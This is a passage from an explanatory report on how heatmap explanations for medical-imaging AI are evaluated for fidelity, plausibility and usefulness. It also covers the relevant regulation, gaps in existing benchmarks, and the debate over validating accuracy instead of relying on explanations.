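- For consistency, the researchers changed the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heatmaps changed noticeably even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable.
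- For plausibility, Ablation-CAM overlapped the lesions significantly better than Eigen-CAM.
- For fidelity, they randomised layers of the network and masked the most highlighted area. Masking the area chosen by Ablation-CAM reduced the detector's accuracy, while masking the area chosen by Eigen-CAM had little effect.

The masking result is reasonable evidence that Ablation-CAM highlighted areas the detector used, though it is not very surprising, since Ablation-CAM itself works by removing features and measuring how the output changes. The fidelity evidence is weaker in one example, where the heatmap changed a great deal after masking but the prediction stayed the same. The researchers took this as a sign of higher fidelity, but in an ordinary deletion test an unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap. They acknowledge that masking can reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to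 the model's reasoning.

The demonstration didn't test usefulness because no clinician took part. The researchers also ran both methods through all of the first three criteria without using them as a filter. They set no thresholds, so a method can't pass or fail until someone defines them. They want thresholds to be defined and justified for each application.

Results on real mammograms may be worse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a study with hit rates of 0.35 for Eigen-CAM and 0.41 for Grad-CAM.

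### Why fidelity should come before plausibility

Testing plausibility before fidelity risks discarding explanations that should be kept because they expose a bad model. *Evaluating Explainability* describes a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this information has low plausibility but high fidelity. The article recommends evaluating the two properties independently, yet under its proposed order this heatmap would fail the plausibility test before anyone tested its fidelity.

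Suppose a classifier detects 100 pneumothoraces, 70 from the chest tube and 30 from the edge of the lung. A faithful method highlights the tube in 70 images and the edge of the lung in 30, so if the tubes lie outside the radiologists' outlines, its hit rate is 0.3. A second method always highlights the edge of the lung and has a hit rate of 1. With a pass mark of 0.5, the filter removes the faithful method and keeps the second. A good fidelity test would then reject the second method too, leaving the developer with no explanation and no warning about the tube. If the fidelity test is poor, the second method would reach clinicians.

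Jin and colleagues put truthfulness first, because an unfaithful heatmap can make clinicians reject a correct output as well as accept a wrong one.

The FDA researchers ordered their tests partly to save resources. That is a good reason to leave tests with clinicians until last, but not to test plausibility before fidelity. Radiologists have to annotate real images before anyone can measure plausibility, whereas the deletion and randomisation tests used for fidelity need no annotations.

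Testing plausibility before fidelity is easier to defend if the developer already knows that the model relies on the lesion, because low plausibility would then indicate a bad explanation method. But developers often want an explanation because they don't know what the model relies on. It would be safer to test fidelity first and then plausibility. A faithful explanation could go to clinicians if it is also plausible; otherwise, the developer should re-examine the model.

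### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device, whether or not the software explains its outputs. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency in 2024. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, the principles say that manufacturers should communicate a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data, and, where appropriate, how the model works. The principles are not binding and do not specify a metric or pass mark for explanations.

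The European Union's AI Act is binding and classifies many medical devices that contain AI as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations and human oversight. The Act sets no metric or pass mark for explanations, and a provider could perhaps comply with clear instructions and no heatmap. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision does not apply to medical devices.

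The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these obligations by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing attributes the delay to a lack of guidance, assessment bodies and harmonised standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law.

ISO and IEC, which set international technical standards, have a specification on explainability called ISO/IEC TS 6254. It describes approaches for AI systems in general and does not set a pass mark for explanations of medical images.

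### What the candidates lack

A benchmark is a shared test that lets teams compare their scores. The table compares three of the proposals with two existing sources of test material, CheXlocalize and the 11-method benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues.

| What a benchmark needs | Jin and colleagues | CLIX-M | *Evaluating Explainability* | CheXlocalize | Kowsar benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared images and models | Images only | No | Images only | Images only | Images only |
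| Several annotators | No | Several raters advised | No, lesions known exactly | Yes | No |
| Fixed faithfulness protocol | Tests suggested | No | Tests suggested | No | Settings of one study |
| Forms other than heatmaps | In principle | Yes | In principle | No | No |
| Wrong AI outputs | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Effect on clinicians' decisions | Not measured | Ratings only | Required but untested | No | No |
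| Thresholds | No | No | No | Human scores for comparison | No |
| A body to maintain it | No | Consensus process planned | No | No | No |

XIMED would partly fill the row on clinicians, and the framework by Savage and colleagues covers forms of explanation other than heatmaps. No proposed standard has a justified threshold or a fixed faithfulness protocol that others have adopted.

### Why the gaps persist

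Sharing images is easier than sharing models. An explanation belongs to a particular model, so a fair comparison of explanation methods requires every team to explain the same network. Companies have little reason to release theirs, and a research network soon becomes outdated. Hospitals also want to know how well the explanations work in the product they are buying, which may behave differently from any research network. A benchmark therefore needs two parts, one that compares methods on a shared network and another that compares products on the same images. Keeping those images secret would stop companies from tuning their products to them, but someone would have to store the images and run the software.

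Annotations take a lot of specialists' time. If three radiologists each spent two minutes on each of 2,000 images, the work would take 200 hours. Specialists also disagree. In the study by Jin and colleagues, neurosurgeons' agreement on the quality of heatmaps was 0.528, below the minimum of 0.667 that researchers usually want. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends that a benchmark for microscope images include annotations from several pathologists and record how far they agree. This would show how reliable the reference annotations are, but it would also make them more expensive to produce.

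Researchers can't standardize a faithfulness protocol until they agree on what should replace the removed pixels. Jin and colleagues used different fills for their two tasks, zero for the brain scans and an average value for the knee images. Attention masking avoids the choice but works only with transformers. Developers could also tune their heatmaps to any fixed protocol, and some could improve their scores just by blurring them.

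Extending a benchmark beyond heatmaps is difficult because different forms of explanation can be compared only by their effect on clinicians' work, which is also the most expensive thing to measure. Annotated images can be reused for years, but a reader study tests one model and one explanation with one group of readers, and its result may no longer apply when the company updates the model.

Wrong outputs are scarce when the AI is good. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, researchers need about 2,000 images to collect 100 natural errors. They can plant errors, but then they also have to invent explanations for them, and these may not resemble what the model would produce. Leaving errors out is worse, because the study then can't show whether clinicians trust false diagnoses. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed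 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. The physicians gave the highest ratings to a box on the image combined with a written report. Across the kinds tested, half of them trusted false diagnoses, which the ratings could not have shown.

Thresholds are missing largely because researchers don't know which proxy metrics predict better decisions. Nobody can justify requiring an IoU of 0.5 instead of 0.3 without evidence that readers do better at 0.5. A threshold for decisions is easier to derive, because how often the AI must be right before an explanation does more good than harm can be calculated from the accuracy formula for reader studies. In the worked example, the AI must be right more than 80% of the time. A hospital could adjust the formula to count a missed cancer as worse than an unnecessary scan.

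The amount of evidence required could also depend on the risk. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* proposes that a simple visual display may be enough for low-risk uses, such as sorting slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk uses would need faithfulness metrics, and high-risk uses would need several validation methods and tests at different sites. Developers would still not know what scores they need to reach on these tests.

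Finally, nobody has a strong reason to pay for a benchmark's upkeep. Researchers get more credit for a new method than for maintaining a test, and companies face no legal requirement to report a standard score. The pathology proposal is to run the benchmark as a public utility. That would suit a resource every company could use, since none would want a competitor to control it.

### The case for validating accuracy instead

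Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam question the purpose of such standards in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They argue that current explanations can't assure a clinician that a model's output is right for a particular patient. A heatmap over part of a lung doesn't show which feature there affected the output, so the clinician has to guess, and will probably assume it was the one a doctor would look for. They recommend testing the model's performance thoroughly, both where developers built it and elsewhere, and caution against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

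Later evidence supports much of this. In studies by Jin and colleagues and Chapagai and colleagues, heatmaps were a poor guide to whether an output was right. Oakden-Rayner and other colleagues also found the chest tube problem without heatmaps, by comparing a classifier's accuracy on patients with and without tubes.

One reply is that accuracy measures results, not the reasons for them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* gives examples of models that seemed accurate because they used shortcuts, and failed when the shortcut was absent. Testing at a second hospital won't reveal that a model relies on chest tubes to detect pneumothorax if most pneumothorax patients there have tubes too. Separate results for patients without tubes would reveal it, but only if someone thought to check. Heatmaps can suggest what to check, and accuracy tests can then confirm whether it matters.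 This is a good argument for giving heatmaps to developers and auditors, but it doesn't show that a radiologist needs one for every patient.

Another reply is that validated accuracy can't guarantee that an individual decision is correct either. If a model is right for 95% of patients, 50 of every 1,000 get a wrong output, and the 95% figure doesn't identify them. Estimates of the model's uncertainty may help by flagging doubtful cases for review, although they too can be wrong for patients unlike those in the training data. This limit of validation doesn't establish that heatmaps overcome it. A company would have to show that clinicians catch more errors with the heatmap than with the uncertainty estimate alone.

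A third group of researchers accepts much of the criticism but wants models that are interpretable by design, so that the explanation is part of the calculation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* finds a strong case for preferring such a model when it performs as well as an opaque one. MedicalPatchNet nearly meets that condition for chest X-rays. But its heatmap doesn't show what the network recognised within each square, so if a highlighted square contains both a lung edge and a chest tube, a radiologist would still have to guess which one mattered.
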